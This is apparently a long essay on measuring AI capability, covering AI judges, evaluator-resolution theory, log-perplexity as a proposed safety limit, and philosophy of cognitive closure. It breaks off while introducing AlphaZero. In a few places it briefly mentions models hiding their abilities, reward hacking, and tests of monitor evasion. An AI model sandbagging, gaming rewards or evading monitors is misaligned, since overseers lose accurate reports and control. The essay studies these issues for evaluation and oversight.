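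AI judges are usually used to mark work that has no answer key. *Findings of the First Teaching Monster Challenge* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares one such judge with people. Teams built AI systems that make a lesson video for a particular pupil, such as a seventh-grader who has never studied genetics. In the preliminary round, 77 teams submitted 1,612 videos. A judge running on Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored each video from 1 to 5 on accuracy, logic, fit to the pupil, and presentation. The ten systems with the highest averages went on to a contest in which 59 people compared videos in pairs.

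The judge easily separated the weak entries, some of them off-topic or placeholder videos, from the rest. Among the top ten, its ranking had almost no relation to the people's ranking, with a rank correlation of −0.17 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). The eventual winner was fourth on the judge's list, and the two videos it scored highest finished eighth and tenth. The judge gave similar marks when it scored the videos again, but its averages for the top ten differed only slightly, from 4.47 to 4.66 out of 5.

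Ten systems are too few to show that the judge's ranking was useless. The judge had also chosen these ten for their high scores, which removed most of the differences it could detect. The human voters are not a perfect standard either, because nobody measured how much pupils learned. But the judge and the voters also disagreed widely in a side test, for which the organisers used a search program to pick existing videos made by people. The judge gave these videos an average of 2.12 for accuracy, mostly because they covered only part of the requested topic, yet human voters preferred them to the second-placed system's videos in six of nine comparisons.

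AI judges also favour models that make the same mistakes as they do. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judges, relying only on their own knowledge, mark 39 models' answers to 8,707 hard questions. They used a multiple-choice version of the questions to measure how often each model was really right. One judge, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model, which scored 41% on the multiple-choice version. It accepted 67% of the answers from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which scored 51%.

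The correlation between a model's marks and the similarity of its mistakes to the judge's averaged 0.84. After Goel and colleagues controlled for the models' accuracy, it was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. They did not prove that similarity causes the higher marks, but it could, because a judge without an answer key compares each answer with its own and so accepts wrong answers that it would have given itself.

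Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. If this trend continues, judges higher up a chain will be more capable than those below them, but they will also make more of the same mistakes as the models they judge.

A panel of judges could help if its members made different mistakes. The standard formula for the number of independent votes in a panel of *k* judges is

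*k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

where *r* is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth only 2.18 independent ones. With the same correlation, even a million judges would be worth fewer than 2.6.

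All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, they would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. Kohli counted a verdict as wrong when it differed from what most of 100 people chose, so some of the shared errors may be cases where the models read the sentences better than the people did.

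*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) also found that machine judges share errors, so ten of them provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Changing the model family, the style of the instructions or the random starting point of training did not remove these errors.

People can correct for a judge's bias by checking a sample of its verdicts. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, it can at most halve the number of answers people have to check. This limit applies to every judge in a chain, because each is by design weaker than the model it judges.

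### A judge as a set of distinctions

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) works out what a judge could establish in principle, whatever its training. The theory describes an agent by what it can tell apart. Things that look the same to an agent form one group, and these groups make up its partition of the world. One agent is at least as sharp as another if it separates everything the other separates. When the agent is a judge, the distinctions it can make are called the evaluator's resolution.

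The theory's one axiom is that an agent's behaviour depends on its input only through what it perceives. If two inputs look identical to an agent, it must respond to both in the same way. This applies to a judge's verdicts as well as to an examinee's answers.

In Mahran's echo test, the judge sends something to the examinee, which passes if the judge cannot tell its reply from the original. Mahran proves that no other test the judge can grade reveals more about which things the examinee can tell apart.

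This example is a smaller version of one from Mahran. Four pupils hand in solutions to a problem. Two have the final answer 3 and two have 8, and in each pair one solution has sound working and the other has flawed working. The judge reads only the final answer, so it sees two groups, the 3s and the 8s. It tests three examinees. The first reads each solution in full. The second reads only the final answer and always sends back sound working. The third also reads only the final answer but mistakes every 8 for a 3.

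| Judge sends | First examinee replies | Second examinee replies | Third examinee replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound 3 | Sound 3 | Sound 3 | Sound 3 |
| Flawed 3 | Flawed 3 | Sound 3 | Sound 3 |
| Sound 8 | Sound 8 | Sound 8 | Sound 3 |
| Flawed 8 | Flawed 8 | Sound 8 | Sound 3 |

The third examinee fails on both 8s. It cannot avoid failing, because it gives the same reply to things the judge sees as different. The first two examinees pass with different replies, but the judge reads both sets as 3, 3, 8, 8, so it cannot tell that the first examinee notices flawed working.

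Two 3s and two 8s can be grouped in 15 ways. Eleven of these put a 3 with an 8, and an examinee that uses any of those groupings must fail. The other four are the judge's own grouping and three finer ones. A pass therefore shows that the examinee can tell apart at least everything the judge can, but it doesn't set an upper limit on the examinee's ability. More questions from the same judge don't help, and the result doesn't reveal when the judge is missing finer distinctions. An upper limit is even harder to establish if the examinee hides its abilities.

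Suppose a second judge reads only the working, so it can tell sound solutions from flawed ones but not 3s from 8s. Neither judge can separate all four solutions alone, but together they can. The second examinee now fails because it returned sound working in place of flawed working. A varied panel can therefore make finer distinctions than any of its members. A new judge helps only if it can separate two things that the rest of the panel can't tell apart.

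This seems to contradict Kohli's result, but Kohli's judges resembled one another and decided by vote. If only one judge in nine notices a flaw, a majority vote discards the objection. To benefit from everything the panel notices, an observer has to follow up lone objections, which works best when he can check them. Voting was not the main problem in Kohli's data, though, because cleverer ways of combining the verdicts closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's performance and what independent judges would have achieved.

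The theory concerns discrimination, not competence. A photocopier would pass any echo test on paper because it copies every page exactly, but it cannot solve anything. Competence requires discrimination, since a pupil who cannot tell two questions apart will get at least one wrong if no answer is right for both. But discrimination is not enough, because a pupil can tell two questions apart without being able to answer either.

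Mahran's proofs also assume that the judge tries every input and that the examinee always gives the same reply to the same input. Real judges can try only a small sample, and language models often vary their answers. If an examinee replies at random to two things it cannot tell apart, its chance of passing on both is at most one in four, and that chance falls quickly with repeated tests.

The theory supports part of the fourth step, since no judge can grade differences it cannot perceive. But tools can extend what a judge perceives. A mathematician with a proof checker can tell valid proofs from invalid ones that looked the same without it, so in Mahran's terms the two together are a sharper judge. Coarse perception can also be enough for ratings, since a spectator who recognises only checkmate can still tell two programs apart if they win different numbers of games.

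The theory also gives no measure of how much sharper one agent is than another. Often neither is sharper, because each sees something the other misses. Mahran expects this to be usual for agents that are built differently, as humans and machines probably are.

### Exams written by the machine

*Measuring ASI* proposes an exam in which the machine sets questions for human experts. The exam does not need a stronger judge, because the observer only has to recognise a right answer when he sees it.

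The main objection is that a problem can be hard to solve because of how somebody made it, as with the product of two secret primes. A reader commenting on Canary Institute's post gave the example of inverting a hash. A hash function turns any text into a short code. Computing the code takes an instant, but for a good hash function nobody knows a better way to recover the text than trying one text after another. A child could type 30 random letters and digits, publish the code and challenge the world's experts to find the text. The experts would fail because there are about 5 × 10^46 possibilities. The child would have an answer that anyone could verify, without needing great intelligence.

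Another commenter pointed to the "Jewish problems", mathematics questions that examiners at Moscow State University used in the Soviet era to keep Jewish applicants out. They have short solutions that are very hard to find. Canary Institute answered that these are in the right spirit, but experts with computers and time are much harder to stump than a frightened applicant in an oral exam.

The proposed fix is to require that another AI, or a fresh copy of the same one, can solve the problem without being given the answer. This rules out the child's password. It would probably also have ruled out the question that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote for the exam, which asked for one particular 20-word sentence. The first letters of its words had to spell part of a quotation from Turing, its Scrabble score had to be 204, and the numerical codes of its characters had to add up to 14,048. Many sentences might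 meet these conditions, so a person who found one could not know whether it was the expected answer. Gemini's own answer does not reach that total as written, because it begins with a capital M, which lowers the sum to 14,016.

A fresh copy of the model is a weak test of the repair because copies think alike. If a model asks which word it has in mind, another copy may guess correctly because it has the same habits, without being more intelligent than a person. A model from a different developer would be a better test, although the evidence on shared mistakes suggests that it would not be fully independent.

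The other AI might also succeed through computing power rather than intelligence. One commenter on *Measuring ASI* suggested a test of factoring a 2,048-bit number, which no current system can do. A large enough quantum computer could do it with a method Peter Shor published in 1994, but that wouldn't make it a superintelligence.

*Measuring ASI* lets human experts use existing tools, including other language models. Once a machine that can pass the exam is on sale, the experts can use it too, and the exam's questions are no longer beyond them. The exam therefore compares a new machine with people who have earlier machines, so its result depends on when it is given.

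Even with these faults, the repaired exam uses a second machine in a way that avoids the regress, because the second AI has to produce an answer that the observer can check without trusting either machine. This limits the exam to checkable tasks. It could not ask for a superb peace treaty, for example, because nobody could verify the treaty's quality by reading it.

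## Text prediction as a yardstick for machine intelligence

Text prediction can be scored without a human or machine judge deciding how good an answer is. A tester takes a text the machine has never seen, asks the machine how likely each possible next word is, and checks its estimates against the word that comes next. The tester doesn't need to understand the text to do this. If predicting text well is a sign of intelligence, the third step of the argument is wrong to claim that observers must judge the machine's choices.

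Text prediction can also test for abilities beyond those of humans. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2023 that predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it. Someone who writes "8,051 = 83 × 97" can choose the factors first and multiply them, but a machine that reads from left to right has to factor 8,051 to predict what follows.

### Average surprise

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token over an enormous amount of text, a stage called pretraining. They score each prediction by its surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The average surprise over a text is the model's log-perplexity, also called its pretraining loss, and a lower value means better predictions.

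*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Text so far | Next word | Probability | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | really | 2% | 3.91 |
| I really | like | 20% | 1.61 |
| I really like | chocolate | 5% | 3.00 |

The average of the three surprises, called the log-perplexity, is 2.84. Raising *e* to that power gives the perplexity, 17.1. This is about the same perplexity as a model would have if it gave equal probability to 17 words, including the correct one, each time. A model that gave each of the three words twice the probability would have a log-perplexity of 2.15 and a perplexity of 8.5.

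The surprises here use the natural logarithm, as do OpenAI's published figures according to Raschka, so their unit is the nat per token. Logarithms to base 2 give bits instead, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Greene (2026) explains in *Compression and Intelligence* that a word's surprise in bits is also the least space needed to store it for a reader who has the same model. A good predictor is therefore a good compressor. Since 2006, Hutter has offered a prize for compressing an extract from Wikipedia, because he thinks compressing text well requires intelligence.

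Log-perplexity has a unit and a natural zero, at which a model would predict every token with certainty. A model at 0.5 could compress a text to half the size that a model at 1.0 could. Log-perplexity is therefore a ratio scale for text prediction, but a model with half the log-perplexity isn't necessarily twice as smart.

### OpenAI's figures

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on November 22, 2026, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki reports the log-perplexity of the company's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the models did not see in training. The paper's table also gives the typical probability each model assigned to the right token, which is *e* to the power of minus the log-perplexity.

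| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | Abilities at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Solving open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year. In a passage Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, Pachocki wrote that groundbreaking results began after an upgrade to a model at about 0.76. He expects more such abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know what they will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them.

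Pachocki prefers this measure to benchmarks because each benchmark is useful only for a limited range of models. The benchmarks used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely saturated by the time of GPT-4, and most of today's would make little sense for GPT-2. The same text can be used to test many generations of models, although Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that he conceded code is a poor test of the general ability of GPT-2 and GPT-3.

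Pachocki also proposed that AI companies agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to the current practice of monitoring the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he did not name a first limit or a date.

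Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, made a broader proposal to limit superintelligence "relative to people". In it, they called perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ". The limits could change as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. OpenAI said that to pass the first limit, a company should mainly have to show that people can monitor its model.

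Unlike IQ, log-perplexity is not capped at the level of the best human, because calculating it involves no comparison with human performance. For the same reason, it cannot show how a model compares with people.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which included Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but argued that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The most important is that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model attempts tasks and developers' software rewards it for doing them well. Models learn to solve scientific problems and write code in this stage.

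IT之家 reports the numbers that Kaplan gave for four OpenAI models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict text almost equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher, which is more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on Epoch's own index. GPT-4.5 predicts best of the four but scores 12 points below o3. If the companies had agreed in 2024 not to go below a loss of 0.89, the agreement would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140.

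Pachocki had already pointed out this weakness. Step-by-step reasoning makes a model far more capable without improving its perplexity. But in his view, pretraining creates the abilities and later training draws them out. If so, o3's abilities were already latent in a model as good at prediction as GPT-4o, and loss measures what developers could get a model to do rather than what it does now. That potential might be the right thing to limit, since a company could draw out more abilities after the model has passed its tests. But it is hard to check, because nobody knows how much remains to be drawn out of any model.

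Kaplan also expects companies to game the measure once it becomes a limit. They might put more effort into reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to maximize its score instead of doing the task. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, mentions another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies could use the wait at the limit to find better ways to train models.

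Kaplan would rather combine several checks: benchmarks of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research, and outside auditors who work inside the companies. He also suggests that companies wait before using a new model to develop the next one.

Some laws decide which models to cover by the computing power used to train them, but loss has an advantage over that measure. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law on frontier AI. A limit on computing power would miss models that improved because their developers used the same power better, but a limit on loss would catch any improvement that came from pretraining.

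### Comparing companies

Log-perplexity is an average per token, and companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models both compress a 1,000-byte file to 200 nats. The first divides the file into 250 tokens, so its log-perplexity is 0.80. The second divides it into 320 shorter tokens, so its log-perplexity is 0.625. The second model looks much better, although both predict the file equally well. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested that companies may need to report bits per byte instead, which would be 0.29 for both models.

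Changes in how OpenAI divides text into tokens could also affect comparisons between its own models. Zvi mentions a concern that the chart does not correct for the new set of tokens OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o.

Scores also depend on the test text. A company that trains on more code will do better on a test made of code, and better still if its code resembles OpenAI's. Mint's *Explained* quotes Pachocki acknowledging that companies use different test texts and train on different mixtures of data. He believes that they can find ways to compare models if they agree to be transparent.

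OpenAI and Microsoft were able to compare their models because OpenAI trusted Microsoft with the private code used as test text. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base, which uses the same tokens as OpenAI's models, scored 0.819, which Suleyman put in the same range as the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. If every company had that text, one of them could train on it and get a better score without having a better model. A company that wanted to stay within a limit would instead want a worse score, and could get one by leaving most code out of pretraining and teaching the model to program later.

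Even on the same text, a model can get the lower loss and be right less often. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, show why in the case of yes-or-no questions. If a model gives its chosen answer a probability *c* every time and is right a fraction *a* of the time, its log-perplexity is

−*a* ln *c* − (1 − *a*) ln(1 − *c*)

A model that is right 90% of the time but always 99% confident scores 0.47, while one that is right 85% of the time and always 85% confident scores 0.42. Lower is better, and the first model does worse because each confident mistake adds a large penalty. Perplexity therefore rewards a model for matching its confidence to its accuracy, as well as for being right.

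Averaging can also hide a mistake. Veličković and colleagues studied models that have to copy a string of digits. If the string is 999 zeros followed by a one, a model that expects another zero at the end and gives the one a probability of 1% copies the string wrongly, but the mistake adds less than 0.005 to its average. They proved that, for a broad class of models, if a model can copy one long string with complete confidence, there are other strings that it copies wrongly with a log-perplexity close to zero.

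In their experiments, perplexity was most likely to favour the wrong model when the test data differed from the training data. The same mismatch arises when one company's model is tested on another company's code.

### The acceleration of 2026

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data for METR. From 2022 to February 2026, log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year. After that it fell by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. A drop from 0.76 to 0.69 would take OpenAI about five and a half months at the new pace, compared with more than three years at the old one.

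In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) objected that METR's report should have considered a simpler explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and Brockman had described the model released around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If gw is right, part of the jump is catching up, and the pace will slow once OpenAI uses up its backlog of ideas and spare computing power. OpenAI similarly attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to AI doing more of the research.

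Neither explanation means that intelligence accelerated sevenfold. Zvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in log-perplexity, although almost three years separate them. OpenAI's models improved enormously in that time, almost entirely through later training, so log-perplexity is a poor measure of how fast they improved. METR estimated Anthropic's acceleration partly from benchmark scores and got a factor of about two.

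The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artifact of the measurement. Zvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI itself says the test text is small.

It is also hard to know how much smarter a model has become when its loss falls by a given amount. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares prediction accuracy in AI to reaction time in people, which is related to intelligence but not proportional to it. Text also contains some unpredictable randomness, such as which of two equally good names a programmer gave to a variable. This sets a floor on loss, and nobody knows how low it is. If the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.6, a model whose loss goes from 0.8 to 0.7 has removed half of its avoidable error, but if the floor is 0.3, it has removed only a fifth. Pachocki expects progress to look slower near the floor, even though small drops in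 loss there will mean larger leaps in intelligence.

### Where people would stand

A limit "relative to people" needs a human score, and OpenAI's chart does not include one. But the mathematician Claude Shannon tested how well people predict text in his 1951 paper, *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*.

Shannon's subject guessed an unfamiliar text one character at a time, using an alphabet of 26 letters and a space, and kept guessing until each character was right. In one 102-character passage, the subject got 79 characters on the first guess and 8 on the second, and needed more than five guesses for only 8. In another test, with 100 letters of a passage already visible, Shannon calculated that the next letter carried between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of information.

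The range is wide because guesses show which letter the subject thought most likely, but not how much more likely. Suppose someone gets 80% of letters on the first guess and the rest on the second. If they were always 80% sure of their first guess, their average surprise is 0.72 bits. If they were certain of 60% of the letters and torn evenly between two options for the others, it is 0.4 bits. In 1978 Thomas Cover and Roger King avoided this problem by having people bet on the next letter, which shows how confident they are. Their estimate was about 1.3 bits.

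A machine's score per token can be converted into bits per character, since a token of English covers about four characters. ZeroEntropy puts the perplexity of strong language models at 5 to 10 per token on varied text, which is 2.3 to 3.3 bits per token, or about 0.6 to 0.8 bits per character. On these rough figures, the models need about half as many bits as Cover and King's gamblers, but their scores fall within Shannon's range.

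The comparison is loose, because the texts and alphabets differ, and a model may have been trained on the book used in the test. OpenAI's own figures are even harder to compare with Shannon's, because they are for code. OpenAI could improve the comparison by having its engineers bet on the next token of the same code. Their score would depend on how long they could think about each token and whether they could search the rest of the code.

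Even a perfect comparison of text prediction would probably put people in the wrong place on a scale of intelligence. According to ZeroEntropy, GPT-2 had a perplexity of about 30 on a collection of Wikipedia articles, or roughly one bit per character, which is within Shannon's range and better than Cover and King's estimate. Pachocki described GPT-2, released in 2019, as arguably the first model that could consistently write coherent paragraphs. By this yardstick it was already about as good as a person, but nobody thinks it was as intelligent as one. A model can get much better at predicting text by learning spellings, names and common phrases from far more text than any person could read. People are mediocre at predicting text for the same reason they are mediocre at mental arithmetic, and a machine can surpass them at either without being able to do most of what they do.

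A limit could still work without a human score. OpenAI's proposed condition for passing the first threshold is that people can monitor the model. Testers can check this by hiding misbehaviour in the model's work and counting how often the monitors find it. The limit would then depend on what people can oversee, however large the gap between their intelligence and the machine's. Testers would use perplexity to decide when to run the tests.

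### Abilities nobody forecast

Log-perplexity reliably ranks models from one company by how well they predict text, if they are tested on the same text divided into the same tokens. Developers can also forecast a model's log-perplexity. Kaplan and colleagues showed in 2020 that it falls in a regular way as developers increase the model's size, its training data and the computing power used to train it.

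They could not forecast what the models would be able to do at each level. Pachocki wrote that it was "not at all clear a priori" that the abilities would appear where they did. Yudkowsky commented on OpenAI's chart that "not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where".

Log-perplexity is an average over all tokens, which is one reason it can hide an important improvement. Suppose that one token in 500 depends on something hard, such as the fix for a subtle bug, and that a new model raises the probability of those tokens from 1% to 90%. Its log-perplexity falls by 0.009. Another model learns nothing about bugs but picks up more of the programmers' habits of layout and naming, and so gives every token 1% more probability, such as 50.5% instead of 50%. Its log-perplexity falls by 0.010. The second model scores slightly better, although only the first can fix the bug.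 Someone who saw only the two scores could not tell that either model had changed in an important way.

Pachocki's levels record which abilities appeared at which scores in one company's models. Zvi asks how much of that link is causal, since loss and mathematical ability have both been improving over time. The model at 0.76 was also trained with better reinforcement learning than its predecessors, so another company's model at 0.76 might not solve open problems, and a model at 0.80 with better later training might. OpenAI can use the pace that METR measured to estimate roughly when it will reach 0.69, but it will have to build and test a model at that score to find out what it can do.

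## Measuring the gap and understanding it

An accountant who has never played chess could add up the results of 1,000 games between two programs. If one of them scored 606 points, he could use the Elo formula to work out that it is about 75 rating points stronger. A grandmaster who studied every game would get the same number. He might be able to explain why the stronger program won, but only if he could follow what it was doing.

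Reports that a new model has gained five points on the Epoch index, or that its log-perplexity has fallen by 0.07, could be exactly right even if nobody knows what the better model does differently.

Whether people could understand the gap depends on what the difference is. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) lists three ways a machine can outdo people. It can calculate more, reason in new ways about things they already know, or know things they don't. Extra calculation is the easiest to understand. Nobody can search 200 million positions a second, as Deep Blue did, but anyone can grasp that it looked at more positions than Kasparov. New reasoning and new knowledge might be harder to understand, and some philosophers think people might never be able to understand part of what a greater mind knows.

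### Minds that stay nine years old

The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in chapter 6 of *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that some part of reality is probably beyond human understanding. He asked readers to imagine a species in which everyone has a permanent mental age of nine, like some people today who cannot come to understand Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism or Gödel's theorem. Its members could talk and know a great deal about their surroundings. Maxwell's equations would still describe the light they saw by, even if no cleverer species existed to notice it.

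He was arguing against philosophers who think it makes no sense to talk about things we could never conceive of. One of the nine-year-olds might wonder whether there are truths that nobody of his kind can understand. There would be, though he couldn't give an example. If the thought makes sense for him, it also makes sense for an adult. The New York Review of Books, reviewing the book, made a similar comparison with a dog, which cannot understand calculus. People may likewise be unable to grasp the concepts that a more advanced physics would need.

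Nagel's argument shows that there could be limits to what humans can understand, but not that any particular machine is beyond them. Such a limit would not prevent people from measuring the gap. A nine-year-old can estimate the rating gap between himself and an adult at draughts from their games, or through players of intermediate strength if he loses every time. His estimate would be as good as anyone's, but it would not help him understand the physics the adult knows.

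In a 1989 article, the philosopher Colin McGinn called a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if the mind's ways of forming concepts cannot be extended to grasp it. Closure depends on the type of mind, so a theory could be closed to monkeys but open to people, or closed to people but open to a machine.

McGinn thought that some ordinary natural property of the brain produces consciousness, but that people cannot understand how. They know consciousness by looking inward, which reveals nothing about the brain, and they know the brain through their senses, which reveal only things in space. McGinn argued that neither could give them a concept of the property that links the brain to consciousness.

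Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, reply that McGinn uses "understanding" in two senses. One is being able to represent a theory, which means writing it down, testing it and calculating with it. The other is feeling that the theory makes sense. They argue that McGinn's arguments show at most that the right theory of consciousness would never feel satisfying, but that people could still find it. Physicists, for example, use quantum mechanics to make extremely accurate predictions, though many say it has never made intuitive sense to them.

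If a smarter machine gave people a theory they could state and apply, they would know what it knew, at least on that subject, even if the theory always seemed strange to them. Vlerick (2014) argues in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure* that a limit on the unaided brain isn't necessarily a limit on a person with notation and instruments. For example, people can multiply two 125-digit numbers on paper, though nobody can do it in their head.

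The comparison with dogs also has a weakness. Dogs have no idea that calculus problems exist, while people can at least ask what makes a machine's plan better than theirs. They might not understand the answer, but being able to ask puts them in a better position than the dog.

### Knowing that there is a better move

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher studied what people can know about their own ignorance. Rescher (2008), in *Vagueness*, calls a property a vagrant predicate if something has it but nobody can identify a thing that does. One example is being a person whom everyone has forgotten. There must be many such people, but anyone who names one has remembered him. Similarly, there are whole numbers that nobody will ever single out.

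Rescher expresses the difference in the notation of logic. Let K stand for "it is known that" and ∃*x* for "there is an *x* such that". Then knowing that something has the property F is

K(∃*x*)F*x*

and knowing of a particular thing that it has F is

(∃*x*)KF*x*

Nicholas Rescher's *Ignorance* (2009) illustrates how you can know that someone exists without knowing who they are. For example, you can know that somebody is in the Library of Congress right now without knowing who. A speed limit gives a more lasting example. Traffic statistics can show that it saved many lives, and some of those people must be alive today. Nobody can find out who they are, because the accidents never happened.

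The loser of a game can be in the same situation. Checkers is a draw if neither player makes a mistake, so a player who loses knows that at least one of his moves turned a position he could have drawn or won into a lost one. This follows from the rules and the result, so he can be certain of it without having any idea which move it was. In Rescher's notation, he has K(∃*x*)F*x* but lacks (∃*x*)KF*x*.

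An observer who faces a stronger machine can reason similarly, though with less certainty. After he chooses a move, or a plan for his company, he can infer from the machine's record that it would probably find a better one. He can't name the better option, because he would have chosen it if he had recognised it as better.

In this example the observer's ignorance is temporary, because he can learn the better move by asking the machine. His only reason to trust the answer may be the machine's track record. In that case he knows which move is better but not why, like a patient who takes the right pill on his doctor's word.

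There are almost certainly good plans that no human will ever think of, but nobody can identify one, which makes the property vagrant in Rescher's strict sense. If a machine describes such a plan to a person, that person has now thought of it, and it stops being an example. However many of the machine's ideas people collect, they will only have a record of what it has taught them, which can't include ideas they were unable to take in.

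Rescher also argues that people cannot measure the total extent of ignorance. An explorer with a globe knows how much of the Earth remains unmapped, but nobody has a comparable map of everything there is to know. He thinks people can still compare what one person or group knows with what another knows. Similarly, ratings measure the distance between two players but not how far either is from perfect play.

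Some facts are out of reach because people lack the concepts they involve. Rescher's example is Julius Caesar, who could not have known that his sword contained tungsten. Caesar was intelligent enough, but nobody had yet formed the concept of tungsten. The concept later became available to everyone, so Caesar, unlike Nagel's nine-year-olds, was limited by when and where he lived.

### Universal explainers

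The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, thinks that every limit on human understanding is like Caesar's. He calls people "universal explainers", who can in principle understand anything that anyone can. He gives his reasons in *David Deutsch*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

Deutsch argues that the brain is a Turing-complete computer, meaning that it can run any program given enough time and memory. Its hardware can therefore limit only its speed and memory, and people can extend both. If somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. On this argument, no concept would be beyond people in principle.

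Deutsch was answering the astronomer Martin Rees, who wrote that just as a chimpanzee can't understand quantum theory, some aspects of reality may be "beyond the capacity of our brains" (quoted in Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*). Deutsch replied that even if aliens had a special piece of brain for such things, it would be a computer too, and people could build an artificial copy and connect it to their own brains.

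If Deutsch is right, a machine can have no advantage in the quality of its thinking apart from speed and memory. It could reach results that people do not reach, but only because it has more time to think or more room to store its thoughts. In theory, the gap could then be expressed in familiar units. The machine might still have vastly more speed or memory than a person, and Deutsch accepts that nobody could finish some calculations within the age of the universe.

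Commenters in the forum discussion *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai* dispute the premises. One points out that a universal computer has unlimited memory and can run any program loaded into it, while a brain has limited memory and nobody can wipe and reload it. People might be stuck with some built-in way of organising language or perception. Deutsch can reply that added memory would remove the first limit, but the theory of computation cannot settle whether the brain has such built-in constraints.

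Another objection is that a person can carry out a calculation without understanding it. A commenter says that with an infinite notebook and infinite time he could probably work out a value of the Ackermann function, but he would have no idea what the result meant. The function grows so fast that even small inputs produce numbers too long to write down. In a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, a man who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook to answer questions in Chinese, and he gives good answers without understanding them. A person working through a superhuman machine's program by hand would be in the same position.

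Deutsch proposes adding hardware to the person, and the same commenter partly agrees. He thinks that if his brain were improved slowly enough that the additions felt like part of him, his future self might come to understand anything. But that future self could not explain it to him as he is now, any more than he could explain the role of group theory in semiconductors to himself in kindergarten. Deutsch's argument, if it works, concerns what people could become. A person who rebuilds his mind until he understands the machine has used his indirect reach, like the club player who beats a grandmaster by writing a chess engine. People who must decide this year whether to trust a machine's plan have to do so with their current brains.

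More than a fifth of American adults scored at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, where some could not find the expiry date on a driving licence. Patel also asked whether they could all learn quantum computing, and Deutsch said yes. Apart from cases of brain damage, he thinks differences among people are a matter of software, which includes a person's culture and what they want to learn. He compared this to the case of a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work.

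Patel countered with studies of identical twins raised in different families, whose IQ scores correlate at about 0.8. Deutsch answered that parents might treat children differently because of some trait nobody has thought to control for. This is possible, but he did not name the trait. Even if he is right, a large share of adults cannot read an official form after years of schooling, so a universal ability is a poor guide to what people will actually understand.

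Universality also seems hard to confirm by observation. Another comment in the same discussion notes that if there is something a human can't think of, then a human can't think of it. People have explained many things that once baffled them, but they could have done so even if there were other things they could never explain.

### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Schut and colleagues tested directly whether people can learn concepts from a superhuman machine, DeepMind's AlphaZero. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that many human chess concepts can still be read from the program's internal calculations. Schut and colleagues looked in AlphaZero for concepts that people did not already have.

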